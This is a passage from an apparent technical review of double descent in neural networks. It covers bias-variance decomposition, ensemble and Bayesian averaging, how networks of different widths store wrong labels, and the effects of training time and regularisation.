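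An input with D dimensions has about D²/2 distinct products of pairs of coordinates, so the analysis assumes that the number of examples grows with D² and the number of hidden units grows in proportion to D. A teacher network of the same kind generates the labels, and noise can be added to them. In this limit, training behaves like training on unlimited data with some extra noise, whose variance comes from both the wrong labels and the limited number of examples.

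With noisy labels and a weight penalty, the equations give a double descent in test error as the number of examples changes. Part of the derivation relies on simplifying assumptions that were checked numerically but not proved.

Width has a different effect here than in the linear models. Once the network has a certain number of units, which is smaller than the input dimension, training reaches the best solution available at any width. Adding more units doesn't change the solution, so the test error stays flat instead of falling again.

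## Bias, variance and averaging several networks

Test error in least squares peaks near the threshold because the fit is unstable there, so changing a few wrong labels would change the coefficients a lot. Researchers can measure bias and variance to test whether deep networks are unstable in the same way. If they are, trained networks should disagree most near the threshold, and averaging the predictions of several networks should flatten the peak. Experiments largely support both predictions. But averaging reduces every kind of disagreement, so the flatter peak is weaker evidence about the effect of wrong labels.

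### The formula

Take one test image and one of a network's outputs, f, such as the probability of a given class. Imagine training many networks of the same width on different training sets and from different random starts, and let m be the average of f over all of them. The target y can also vary if the test labels are noisy, so let t be its average. Then

average of (f − y)² = (m − t)² + average of (f − m)² + average of (y − t)².

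The three terms are the squared bias, the variance and the irreducible noise. The formula follows from writing f − y as (m − t) + (f − m) − (y − t) and expanding the square. The cross terms average to zero because f has mean m, y has mean t, and the test label is independent of training.

Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 to the true class, and the target is 1. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.16 and 0, which average 0.267. The mean output is 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.107. Predicting the mean gives a squared error of 0.16, because averaging removes the variance among these three outputs and leaves the bias. In general, averaging M independently trained networks divides the variance by M.

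The irreducible noise is the variance of the test labels for a given image, which no network can reduce. It is zero if the test labels are clean and the image determines the class.

The formula is exact for squared error but not for classification error. Averaging usually lowers the classification error, but this is not guaranteed, because a vote makes a mistake more likely when most networks make the same one. For example, if 60% of networks choose the same wrong class for an image and 40% choose the right one, a vote of many networks is almost always wrong.

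### Measuring bias and variance in deep networks

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), Yang, Yu and colleagues measured bias and variance in ResNet34s, a deeper relative of ResNet18. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with squared error and varied the width from 2 to 64 channels (16 is standard).

At each width, Yang and colleagues split the 50,000 training images at random into two halves and trained one network on each. Half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs is an unbiased estimate of the variance. They used three random splits, which meant training six networks per width. They then subtracted the variance from the average test error to get the squared bias. This works better than estimating the bias from the average of two networks, because the error of that average still includes half the variance. When they compared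 two separate portions of the data, the bias estimates differed by about 0.6% and the variance estimates by about 3%.

The squared bias fell steadily with width, while the variance rose and then fell. Without added noise, the variance was small compared with the bias, so the total error kept falling as width increased. Bias and variance followed the same pattern in other convolutional networks, on CIFAR-100, and in networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

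The shape of the error curve depends on the relative size of the bias and the variance. As networks get wider, the error falls steadily if the bias dominates, and rises and then falls if the variance dominates. Double descent occurs in the intermediate case, where the bias dominates in narrow networks, but the variance then rises faster than the bias falls.

Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet34s on sets of 10,000 images after replacing 10% or 20% of the labels with random draws from all ten classes, so about 9% or 18% of the labels were wrong. The variance grew with the noise, and the total error showed double descent. This supports the idea that wrong labels raise the peak by making trained networks differ more from one another. The estimates are less precise than in the main experiment because they come from a single split of the data into five sets, which gives five networks per width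 and noise level.

They also used a generalised formula to measure the bias and variance of cross-entropy. Without added noise, the total loss rose and then fell, so its variance outweighed its bias. This fits the finding that loss can peak where classification error does not.

A hump in the variance does not by itself identify the interpolation threshold. Yang and colleagues analysed a linear network whose random first layer stays fixed, with noiseless labels and far more training examples than input dimensions. If the layer has a share g of as many units as the input has dimensions, then for g up to 1 and with almost no weight penalty

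squared bias = (1 − g)², variance = g(1 − g).

The variance is highest at g = 0.5, although the network is still far too small to fit its training set. Here the variance comes from the random first layer, which keeps a different part of the input in each network. The squared bias and the variance add up to 1 − g, which falls steadily as g increases.

### Splitting the variance by source

Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on different images and, in the noise experiment, with different wrong labels. Each training run also has its own random elements, such as the starting parameters, so the measured variance combines several sources.

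Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, showed how to separate the sources of variance. One way to picture this is a grid of trained networks in which each row has its own training set and each column its own random initialization.

- The variance between the row averages comes from the training set alone.
- The variance between the column averages comes from the random start alone.
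- The rest is an interaction: variation that arises only from particular combinations of training set and start.

Earlier work had no separate term for the interaction. According to Adlam and Pennington, Neal and colleagues used a standard formula that splits the variance into two parts, and this counted the interaction as variance from the random start. Applying the formula in the other order counts it as variance from the data, so the order determines which source the peak is attributed to.

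Adlam and Pennington calculated the bias and all the variance terms for a random-features model with noisy labels, treating the training inputs and the label noise as separate sources of variance. They proved that, without a weight penalty, the bias never rises with width and only interaction terms become infinite at the interpolation threshold.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, analysed almost the same model and concluded that the peak comes entirely from the variances due to label noise and random initialisation. The two results agree once the interactions are assigned to groups. The last column of the table shows what happens to each term when one averages M models with different random starts, all trained on the same data.

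| Source of variance | At the threshold | Group in the analysis by d'Ascoli and colleagues | Average of M models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | finite | sampling | unchanged |
| Random start | finite | initialisation | 1/M as large |
| Inputs and start together | infinite | initialisation | 1/M as large |
| Inputs and label noise together | finite | label noise | unchanged |
| Inputs, start and label noise together | infinite | label noise | 1/M as large |

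In this model, label noise adds no variance by itself or through its interaction with the random initialization alone. The variance term for the interaction between the training inputs and the initialization doesn't depend on label noise, which explains why random-features models have a peak in test error even when every label is correct.

The tiny singular values that cause the peak in least squares can explain this interaction. They arise when some combination of features hardly varies across the training set, which depends on both the features and the training examples. Redrawing either would give a different combination a tiny singular value, and so produce large errors in a different direction. Errors in unrelated directions cancel when averaged.

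d'Ascoli and colleagues explain the initialisation variance in a similar way. A random-features model can't represent everything its activation function produces, and the part it can't represent behaves like a second kind of noise. At the threshold, the model fits this noise along with the wrong labels. With more features, both kinds spread out and partly cancel.

Their calculation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations with 200 input dimensions matched it closely. Adlam and Pennington used random matrix theory for their version.

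Averaging M models removes the part of the noise variance that becomes infinite, even if all the models have fitted the same wrong labels (last column of the table). A flatter peak after averaging therefore shows that the models fitted the wrong labels in different ways, not that those labels were harmless.

### Early ensemble experiments

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined by averaging or voting. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) used ensembles to explain the second descent. It argues that random initialization makes a finite network's output fluctuate around that of an infinitely wide network, which raises the test error. On this account, wider networks have lower test error because their outputs fluctuate less.

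According to *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020), the fluctuations shrink as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the width roughly quadruples N, so it halves the variance. Both papers conclude that, with a fixed computing budget, it is best to average networks only slightly wider than the threshold. Exactly at the threshold, the variance is too large for a modest ensemble to remove.

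d'Ascoli and colleagues tested their theory on networks with five layers, trained to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. They gave the networks only ten numbers per image and compared single networks with averages of 20. When they forced the parameters to stay close to their starting values (the "lazy" training in which a network behaves like a linear model), the test error of the average was roughly flat beyond the threshold, at about 30 units per layer. When the parameters could move further, the average did best around the threshold and got worse at larger widths. This suggests that, in networks that learn their features, averaging can do more than just remove the fluctuations of an infinitely wide network.

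### Voting with fresh wrong labels

Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNet18 networks at each width with 15% label noise and combined their predictions on each test image by vote. This lowered the test error most around the interpolation threshold, as the variance account predicts. They also tested five-network ensembles of plain networks with no added noise, and describe both experiments as consistent with their explanation of the peak.

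In the 15% experiment, however, Nakkiran and colleagues drew new wrong labels for each of the five networks. An image of a cat might be labeled "truck" in one training set and "cat" in the other four. The chance that an image has a wrong label in at least three of the five sets is about 2.7%, so the five sets together gave much cleaner labels than any one of them.

The vote therefore averages over random starts and also averages out the label noise. The experiment is good evidence that networks at the threshold vary a lot when both change, but it doesn't separate their contributions. It is also a poor guide to practice, since someone with a single noisy dataset can't redraw the wrong labels.

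### Averaging with the same wrong labels

Cheng and Spiegel gave every network the same wrong labels. The members of their ensembles of plain networks, trained with 20% of the labels redrawn, differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the images. They trained 64 networks at each width and averaged the predicted probabilities of one to 64 of them. For smaller ensembles, they reported the mean over 20 random selections of networks.

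Single networks made more errors at k = 10 than at k = 8, but ensembles of 32 or more networks made fewer. With 32 and 64 networks, test error fell monotonically over the whole range of widths, so averaging removed the peak even though every network was trained on the same wrong labels.

The number of networks needed to reverse the rise between the two widths gives a rough idea of how large the variance is. Averaging M networks reverses the rise once the growth in variance, divided by M, is smaller than the fall in bias. If this held for classification error as it does for squared error, the variance would grow tens of times as much as the bias falls.

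Averaging worked less well with fully random labels. The peak in test loss shrank as Cheng and Spiegel added networks, but the loss still rose between k = 10 and k = 14 with 16 networks, the most they trained at this noise level.

Part of this peak may come from the small size of the ensemble. Suppose each network puts nearly all its probability on one class, chosen at random because the labels carry no information. The chance that none of 16 networks picks a test image's label is 0.9¹⁶, or about 18.5%. When this happens, the average gives the label almost no probability, and the loss is very high. With 64 networks the chance would be about 0.1%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a large enough ensemble would have removed the peak.

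### Bayesian averages

A Bayesian predictor averages over all possible settings of a network's parameters. It weights each setting by how plausible it was before training (the prior) and by how well it predicts the training labels. No one can compute this average exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with a sample of networks.

Wilson and Izmailov had already found that such an average can remove double descent. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) they trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100, with the original labels and with 10% or 20% of the labels reshuffled. They compared three predictors:

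- a single network trained with stochastic gradient descent;
- SWAG, which takes 20 sample networks from a region around the solution that one training run reaches;
- MultiSWAG, which does the same for several independent runs.

With 20% of the labels reshuffled, MultiSWAG's test error and test loss both fell steadily with width, whereas SWAG still showed a clear double descent. MultiSWAG averaged 200 networks from ten independent runs, and SWAG averaged 20 from around one solution. Networks from around one solution share most of its mistakes, while independent runs make different ones, so the benefit of averaging depends on how different the networks are as well as how many there are.

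Cheng and Spiegel used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). To each gradient step, SGLD adds a term that moves the parameters towards values that are plausible under the prior, and a small amount of random noise. If it runs long enough, it visits parameter settings in proportion to their Bayesian weights. Cheng and Spiegel ran eight chains of 200,000 steps at each width, discarded the first half of each chain, and saved predictions every 10,000 steps after that, which gave 80 sets of predictions per width.

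With 20% of labels redrawn, the loss of this average had no pronounced peak. With fully random labels, the average had a loss of 2.303 nats at k = 14, the same as a uniform guess. Single networks had a loss of 8.659 nats.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the pull and the random kicks may also keep each sampled network from fitting every wrong label. If they do, part of the improvement comes from memorising less. The ensembles of ordinarily trained networks are a cleaner test of averaging alone.

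### The four-term bound

Cheng and Spiegel connect these experiments to a theorem from universal compression, the study of how well one can encode data without knowing the process that produced it. The two are related because a predictor that gives each observed outcome a high probability can also store the data in a short code, so cross-entropy is a code length.

The theorem shows that the excess test loss, the loss above the lowest value any predictor could reach, is at most the sum of four terms.

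- Approximation and shift is the difference between how ordinary training does on the real data and how it would do on data from the closest match within the family of networks. It is zero if some network of that width gives exactly the true probabilities.
- Batch regret is the worst-case cost of learning from a limited sample, even for the best possible prediction rule. It never falls when the family of networks grows, so it can't cause a second descent.
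- Prior cost is the extra worst-case loss from using a particular Bayesian prior instead of that best rule.
- The gap between ordinary training and Bayes is the worst-case cost of choosing one best-fitting network instead of averaging over many.

Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the last term produces most of the peak. They calculated the terms exactly for a toy model that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal bins and estimates the probability of a class in each bin from 64 examples. With four or more bins, the first term was zero, the batch regret rose steadily with the number of bins, and the gap peaked. A bin with only one or two examples often gets an overconfident estimate. When there are very many bins, most are empty and get a neutral estimate of 0.5, which limits the error.

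For deep networks, the argument depends on the experiment with random labels. In that experiment, the first term is exactly zero because a network whose last layer is all zeros gives every class the same probability. If the gap were large, we would expect the large difference observed between single networks and the sampled average.

The difference is a lower bound on the gap only if SGLD samples exactly from the Bayesian average, and Cheng and Spiegel did not show that their chains had converged. Longer chains and smaller steps changed the loss by at most 0.019 nats. But with 20% of labels redrawn, they changed the predictions by 0.065 to 0.117 in total variation, so about 7% to 12% of the probability shifted between classes.

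It is also unclear how tight the bound is. Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the batch regret, the prior cost or the worst-case gap for their networks, and the sum of the four terms could be far above the actual loss. A peak in an upper bound does not imply a peak in the loss. With 20% noise, the first term may not be zero, so it could account for part of the peak.

### Why averaging does not settle the cause

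The ensembles whose networks were trained on the same wrong labels are the strongest evidence that the peak in test error is mainly variance. If networks near the threshold all made the same mistakes, averaging 32 of them would leave the peak in place.

But an ensemble is also a bigger model. Thirty-two plain networks at k = 10 have about 1.25 million parameters in total, not far below the 1.56 million of a single network at k = 64, which is well into the second descent. In the random-features theory, averaging infinitely many models beyond the threshold gives the same predictor as making one model infinitely wide, and both reduce the same variance. The success of averaging therefore supports the variance account of the second descent, but it can't show that a single wide network works by averaging many smaller ones inside it.

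Averaging also can't show where the variance comes from, because it reduces disagreement whether the cause is wrong labels, hard images or unstable optimisation. To isolate the effect of wrong labels, an experiment would have to compare ensembles trained with and without wrong labels, and vary the labels and the random starts separately, as in the grid of Adlam and Pennington.

The networks with fixed wrong labels show that memorising wrong labels is not enough to cause the peak. Beyond the threshold, every member of the ensemble reproduces those labels, and so does their average, yet the test error of the average keeps falling with width. The harm near the threshold must depend on how a network fits the wrong labels, particularly how much each wrong label affects its predictions for other images.

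## How wide networks store wrong labels

Several groups have inspected trained networks of different widths to find out why wrong labels do less damage in the wider ones. Most measured something that changes along with test error, which shows only a correlation. Two groups also intervened, one by changing which labels were wrong and the other by editing the weights of trained networks.

### Decision regions near the threshold

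A decision region is a connected set of inputs that a network assigns to the same class. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, mapped these regions in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, using the recipe of Nakkiran and colleagues. One set of networks had the original labels and another had 20% wrong labels. With the wrong labels, test error reached a local minimum at width k = 4 and peaked at k = 10.

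A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so nobody can draw the regions directly. Somepalli and colleagues instead used planes that each pass through three training images, where every point is a weighted mix of the three. They recorded the network's prediction at 2,500 points on each plane.

With noisy labels, the plane looked smooth at k = 4, but the network fitted only one of the three images. At k = 10 it fitted all three, and the plane broke up into many small regions, even though all three images had correct labels. The plane was less fragmented at k = 20, and at k = 64 the regions were large and smooth.

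They then calculated three scores to check that this pattern was general.

- Fragmentation is the number of separate regions on a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes. With noisy labels it peaked sharply near the threshold. It also had a small peak near k = 7 without added noise.
- Reproducibility is the share of points at which two separately trained networks predict the same class. It was high for narrow and wide networks and dropped near the threshold, which agrees with the evidence that variance peaks there.
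- The margin is the distance from a training image to the edge of its region, averaged over ten random directions. It grew with width from k = 10 onwards.

The margins of mislabelled images also grew with width. At k = 10 these images lay very close to the edge of their regions, and at k = 64 they lay near the middle. This is evidence against a natural explanation of the second descent, that wide networks shrink the region around each mislabelled image until hardly any new image falls inside it, because the margins should then shrink as well. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the peak comes mainly from the extra fragments, which aren't necessary for fitting the wrong labels.

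This weakens the shrinking explanation but doesn't rule it out. A step in a random direction adds something like faint static to an image, which isn't how real photographs of different cats differ from each other. A region could grow in random directions and still contain fewer real photographs. The experiment is also correlational, since it varied width and label noise but not fragmentation itself.

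Somepalli and colleagues also measured training error separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled images. At k = 4 the networks had not fitted the wrong labels. At k = 10 they had fitted most of the correct labels but still missed some of the wrong ones, so test error peaked before training error reached zero.

### Smooth fits around wrong labels

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba and colleagues measured how abruptly the loss changes when a training image changes slightly. They calculated the loss on altered copies of each image, along with the loss's slope (how fast it changes with the pixel values) and curvature. They averaged the slope and curvature along paths that start at a training image and pass through copies with less and less fine detail. The main experiment used plain convolutional networks with 20% label noise and three random seeds per width.

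Slope and curvature both peaked near the threshold and then fell quickly as width grew. The same happened in ResNet18s, and on CIFAR-100 without added noise.

The polynomial example of Nakkiran and colleagues has narrow spikes at the data points, but Gamba and colleagues found none. Their widest networks confidently gave the wrong label to both a mislabelled image and altered copies of it. Smooth fitting therefore does harm near a mislabelled image, because a very similar new image will probably get the same wrong class.

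One explanation for the second descent is that wide networks become reliable around correctly labelled images in exchange for being wrong around mislabelled ones. Networks near the threshold don't fit even the correctly labelled images smoothly, so small changes to those images can cause mistakes. With 20% noise, there are four correct labels for every wrong one, so test error falls on average as networks widen.

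To test this, Gamba and colleagues picked 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 at random, corrupted 80% of the labels in those classes, and left the other 80 classes alone. The loss still became smoother with width around both kinds of images, but the test error showed double descent only on images from the untouched classes. They also trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with every label corrupted. These networks fitted their labels more and more smoothly beyond the threshold, while their test accuracy stayed close to chance.

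This experiment intervenes on the labels and shows that smoothness alone does not lower test error. Smoothness helps where most of the nearby training labels are right. Gamba and colleagues note that a more direct test would check whether mistakes on test images depend on how close those images are to mislabelled training images. Their experiment by class is a simpler substitute. The altered copies stay close to the original photograph, so the results give little evidence of how far a wrong label's influence extends to different photographs of the same kind of object.

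### The neighbours of a mislabelled image

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, from which the output layer computes the class scores. Gu and colleagues used these features to study where networks place mislabelled images. For each mislabelled image, they found the correctly labelled training images with the most similar features and took their most common label. They then calculated P, the share of mislabelled images for which this label was the true class.

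If P is high, the network has placed a cat photograph labelled "truck" among the other cats, and only the output layer separates it from them. The network would then place a new cat photograph among correctly labelled cats and probably classify it correctly. The results depended on the architecture.

| Networks (10% and 20% of labels redrawn) | P before the threshold | P beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
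| One hidden layer, MNIST | around 70% | nearly 100% |
| Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | rises to about 60%, then falls | rises again to about 60% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | rises, then falls | zero |

In the first two rows, P rose and fell roughly in step with test accuracy, which Gu and colleagues took as a sign that wide networks isolate the wrong labels. They acknowledge that the ResNet18 results contradict this account. In wide ResNets, the neighbours of a cat labelled "truck" were trucks, so the layers before the output had already grouped the image with the class of its wrong label. The ResNets' test error still fell again beyond the threshold, so a second descent can't require keeping mislabelled images among their true class in the last hidden layer. Keeping them there may still help to explain why the wide plain networks were more accurate than the wide ResNets when labels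 were noisy.

Umar and colleagues compared whole sets of features, using a measure called information imbalance. To find out how well features A predict features B, take each of N images, find its nearest neighbour according to A, and rank that neighbour among all the images by its distance according to B. The closest image has rank 0. Then

imbalance from A to B = (2/N) × average rank.

A value near 0 means that nearest neighbours under A are also close under B, and a value near 1 means that A gives no information about distances under B. With 2,000 images, an average rank of 100 gives a value of 0.1. The value from A to B can differ from the value from B to A, so the measure can also show which set of features is more informative.

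They computed the imbalance on 2,000 test images for their MNIST networks and their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The imbalance between the hidden features of networks that differed only in their starting parameters showed double descent as width grew. Its first minimum was at about the same width as the lowest test error before the peak. In very wide networks, the imbalance approached zero at every noise level, but test error did not.

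At large widths, networks trained on clean labels and on noisy labels also learned nearly interchangeable features. In narrow networks, the features learned from noisy labels were slightly more informative. Beyond the threshold, the features learned from clean labels were slightly more informative, until the difference faded.

The remaining damage was in the output layer. With clean labels, the hidden features of a wide network predicted the distances between its class scores almost perfectly. Label noise made these predictions much worse, and more noise made them worse still. In the convolutional networks, this decline appeared only in the final step from the last hidden layer to the scores.

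These results are also correlational, and they may partly reflect how little a very wide network needs to change its features. Umar and colleagues suggest that at large widths the features come to resemble random ones, which are enough for the output layer to fit any labels. Heavy noise does still affect the features, however, because when they trained networks on entirely random labels and then used the features for the real task, accuracy was lower than with untrained random features.

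The ResNet18 measurements by Gu and colleagues don't contradict this, because they cover mislabelled training images, while Umar and colleagues measured test images and did not study ResNets. A network can move its mislabelled training images to the wrong class and still arrange new images sensibly.

### Recovering the rule in modular addition

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu used a task whose correct answers follow a known formula, unlike the labels of photographs. The network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder of a + b after division by 113. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, they used half for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They then replaced a share of the training answers with random wrong ones.

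The networks have one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units. Each unit has three lists of 113 weights, one for the possible values of a, one for those of b and one for the possible answers. It adds its weights for the given a and b, applies the activation function, and multiplies the result by each of its answer weights to get its contribution to that answer's score. Liu and Lu trained the networks for 200,000 steps, using all the training pairs at each step. As width increased, test error showed double descent, although with some activation functions accuracy stopped improving at the largest widths.

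An exact solution is known for units that square their input. In this solution each of a unit's three lists is a cosine wave with the same frequency ω, which is the number of full cycles over the 113 values. The starting points of the waves, called phases, also have to match: the phase for a plus the phase for b must equal the phase for the answer. Squaring the sum of two waves produces their product, and

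cos x · cos y = ½ cos(x + y) + ½ cos(x − y),

so the unit's output contains a wave that depends only on a + b. Summed over units with all frequencies and varied phases, the unwanted terms cancel, and the score of an answer c is proportional to

cos(2π(a + b − c)/113) + cos(2π · 2(a + b − c)/113) + … + cos(2π · 56(a + b − c)/113).

This sum is 56 for the correct answer and −½ for every other one.

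No exact solution is known for ReLU units, but the trained ReLU networks also had wave-like weights. Liu and Lu therefore guessed that the strongest wave in each unit encodes the rule and that the rest mostly stores wrong labels. They separated the two without retraining, as follows.

1. Take one unit's 113 answer weights and write them as a sum of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier transform).
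2. Find the frequency with the largest wave.
3. Remove all the other frequencies from the answer weights.
4. Keep that same frequency, and no other, in the unit's weights for a and for b, even if another frequency is stronger there.
5. Repeat this for every unit. Different units may keep different frequencies.
6. Build one network from the waves that were kept and a second from everything that was removed, and test both.

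The network built from the strongest waves had near-perfect test accuracy, even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. The network built from the rest still reproduced many of the wrong answers and did poorly on new pairs. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the answers it had memorised outweighed the rule in its output.

The filter works because the rule and the exceptions are spread differently across frequencies. The rule needs only one wave per unit. A change to a single weight, such as the weight for a = 17, spreads evenly over all frequencies, so the filter removes nearly all of it.

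Label noise of 80% is less extreme here than it sounds, because the wrong labels are spread over 112 possible answers. A pair's label is still 28 times as likely to be the correct answer as any particular wrong one. With ten classes and 80% noise, it would be only 2.25 times as likely.

The phases are the best evidence that the filter finds the rule instead of creating it. The filter turns any weights into waves, but it does not adjust their phases to each other. After filtering, the phases for a and b added up to roughly the phase for the answer, as in the exact solution, though the match got worse as the noise increased. Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU function in trained networks with squaring or with a mirror-image ReLU. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. So the memorised answers, unlike the rule, depend on the exact shape of the activation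 function.

A similar edit worked on a Transformer trained on noisy addition. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer had these effects:

| Accuracy on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled training pairs | 100% | 98.1% |
| Wrongly labelled training pairs | 100% | 36.8% |
| Test pairs | 76.8% | 87.8% |

Liu and Lu also tried a method that requires no knowledge of the task. They ranked units by the largest contribution each could make to a score, then kept however many top units gave the best validation accuracy. This improved test accuracy, particularly at low noise, but far less than filtering did. Filtering only the selected units was also less accurate than filtering the whole network. The rule is therefore spread over many units, and many of those units also help store wrong labels.

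These edits are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than the measurements on image classifiers that the rule and the wrong labels coexist in the same weights. They don't explain why the unedited network's test error falls as it gets wider. The filter also relies on knowing that the solution consists of waves, and nobody has a comparable description of how to identify a cat in a photograph.

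### Which labels a network fits first

The usual view is that networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces this view to a 2017 paper by Arpit and colleagues and notes that many methods for training on noisy labels depend on it. These methods treat an example as probably correctly labelled if its loss stays small.

Gamba and colleagues found a similar order across widths. Their narrow networks fitted mostly images with correct labels and had close to zero accuracy on the wrong labels, which only wider networks could fit. They measured this at the end of training, so the result concerns capacity rather than training time.

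Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, explain why networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. During training, similar images push the network's parameters in similar directions, and in a two-class task a wrong label reverses the push. Suppose that 100 images of one class are so alike that their pushes differ only in sign and size, and 20 of them have the wrong label. At the start, 80 push one way and 20 the other, so the network moves towards the correct class and its loss on the 20 mislabelled images rises.

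Each push equals the gap between the label and the predicted probability f of the correct class. The pushes from the correct labels total 80(1 − f) and those from the wrong labels total 20f, so they cancel at f = 0.8. Once this shared push is gone, only the differences between individual images remain, and the network can use them to memorise the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for fully connected networks under mild assumptions and confirmed it in experiments with deep networks. The result requires that fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

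Liu and Lu found that in modular addition, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones early in training. This happened in networks on both sides of the threshold and with several optimisers, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. They explain that the two groups of examples pushed the weights in partly conflicting directions, but the loss fell on both, and the loss per example fell faster in the smaller group.

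They also report the effect on MNIST, in a three-layer network trained on all the images at once. That evidence doesn't hold up, because a network that has learned nothing about the wrong labels will still match some of them by chance. If it predicts the true class for a share A of the images, its other predictions match a randomly chosen wrong label one time in nine, so it matches (1 − A)/9 of the wrong labels.

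| Wrong labels | Training step | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on wrong labels | Chance matches, (1 − A)/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

Every value is within about half a point of chance. After one step, the network was worse than random guessing at recognising digits, which made its accuracy on the wrong labels look high by comparison. The MNIST results therefore fit the usual order, and the conflict is limited to arithmetic.

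Liu and Lu suggest that batch size matters. When every step uses all the examples, the push towards a particular wrong label repeats at each step, whereas with small batches it occurs only at some steps. Batch size may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the theory of Liu and colleagues also uses all the examples at each step and predicts that the network learns correct labels first.

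The task probably matters more. Photographs of cats resemble each other, so their correct labels reinforce one another from the start. In modular addition, two different pairs with the same answer never share a number in the same position, because if a is the same, b must be too. At the start of training the network has no similarity between these pairs to use, so it has to memorise the correct answers as well as the wrong ones. Test accuracy improves much later, once the network has found the rule.

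Addition may even favour the wrong labels early on. Suppose the pair (a, b) is wrongly labelled c. One other pair that starts with a has c as its correct answer, and so does one that ends with b. If those pairs are in the training set with correct labels, they help the network link a and b to c. A correctly labelled pair has no such helpers, because no other pair that shares one of its numbers has the same correct answer. With half the pairs used for training, a wrong label has on average 0.95 helpers at 5% noise and 0.7 at 30%, which fits the larger gap at low noise. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. One could test it by training the same networks on a task in which examples with the same answer resemble each other.

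For image classifiers, the evidence still supports the view that the U-shaped stage occurs because networks use extra width first to learn patterns that many images share and later to fit wrong labels. But the arithmetic networks also show double descent, so the peak can appear even if a network doesn't fit the correct labels first during training.

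## Training time, regularisation and sample size

Widening a network, training it for longer, removing training examples or weakening a penalty on its parameters can each bring it to the point where it just fits its training set. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore proposed locating the peak in test error by what the whole training procedure can fit instead of by the number of parameters.

### Effective model complexity

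Their measure is effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of examples that a procedure can fit to within a small tolerance ε. For a training set of n examples, their hypothesis has three parts:

- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change that raises EMC lowers the test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any change that raises EMC also lowers the test error.
- If EMC is close to n, a change that raises EMC may lower or raise the test error.

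Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose the training-error threshold ε, and their value of 0.1 is too high when few labels are wrong. At 5% label noise, a network that fits every correct label and no wrong one has a training error of 5%. It therefore meets the threshold, yet the peak at 5% noise appears only when networks fit wrong labels too.

Nakkiran et al. have no formula for how far EMC must be from n to count as "sufficiently" smaller or larger. They call the range around EMC = n the critical interval, and its width depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they don't fully understand. The hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall inside this interval, so only experiments outside the interval can refute the hypothesis. EMC itself can be found only by training.

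### Training for longer

Longer training raises effective model complexity, so narrower networks can fit the training set and the peak should move to a smaller width. This happened in the ResNet18s with 15% label noise, where the region of high test error followed the interpolation threshold.

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same shift in networks that generate images by learning to remove noise from them. A peak across widths appeared only after enough training steps, and it moved towards smaller widths as training continued. The experiment did not involve wrong class labels, so it supports the effect of training time but not that of label noise.

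If training is too short, the peak can vanish, because the tiny singular values that cause it are the last to affect the fit. In least squares, gradient descent with step size η covers a share 1 − (1 − ηa²)^t of the distance to its final coefficient after t steps along a direction with singular value a, so the time needed grows as 1/a². With 1,000 examples, the slowest direction takes about 34 times as many steps as the fastest when there are 2,000 features, and roughly four million times as many when there are 1,000.

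Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, tested how optimiser settings affect the test-error peak in random-features models trained on MNIST digits. A low learning rate, a rapidly decaying one, and batches of 256 or more images each removed the peak, even though training lasted 1,000 epochs. Training for 10,000 epochs brought it back. With more than three features per example, the low learning rate hardly changed the test error, so slow training mainly helped models near the interpolation threshold. Networks with one trained hidden layer gave consistent results. Liu and Flanigan conclude that the peak appears if and only if the optimiser reaches a low enough training loss.

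### One network over the course of training

Nakkiran and colleagues also tracked test error by epoch at fixed width, using ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a wide network, test error fell, rose until the training error was near zero, and fell again, a pattern they called epoch-wise double descent. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the training set by the end had a U-shaped test error curve, so it did best when training stopped early. In a small network, test error fell throughout training.

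The pattern appeared with three optimisers and three kinds of learning-rate schedule. At 10% label noise, test error could be lower at the end of training than at its first minimum, so stopping when the error starts to rise may miss the better network.

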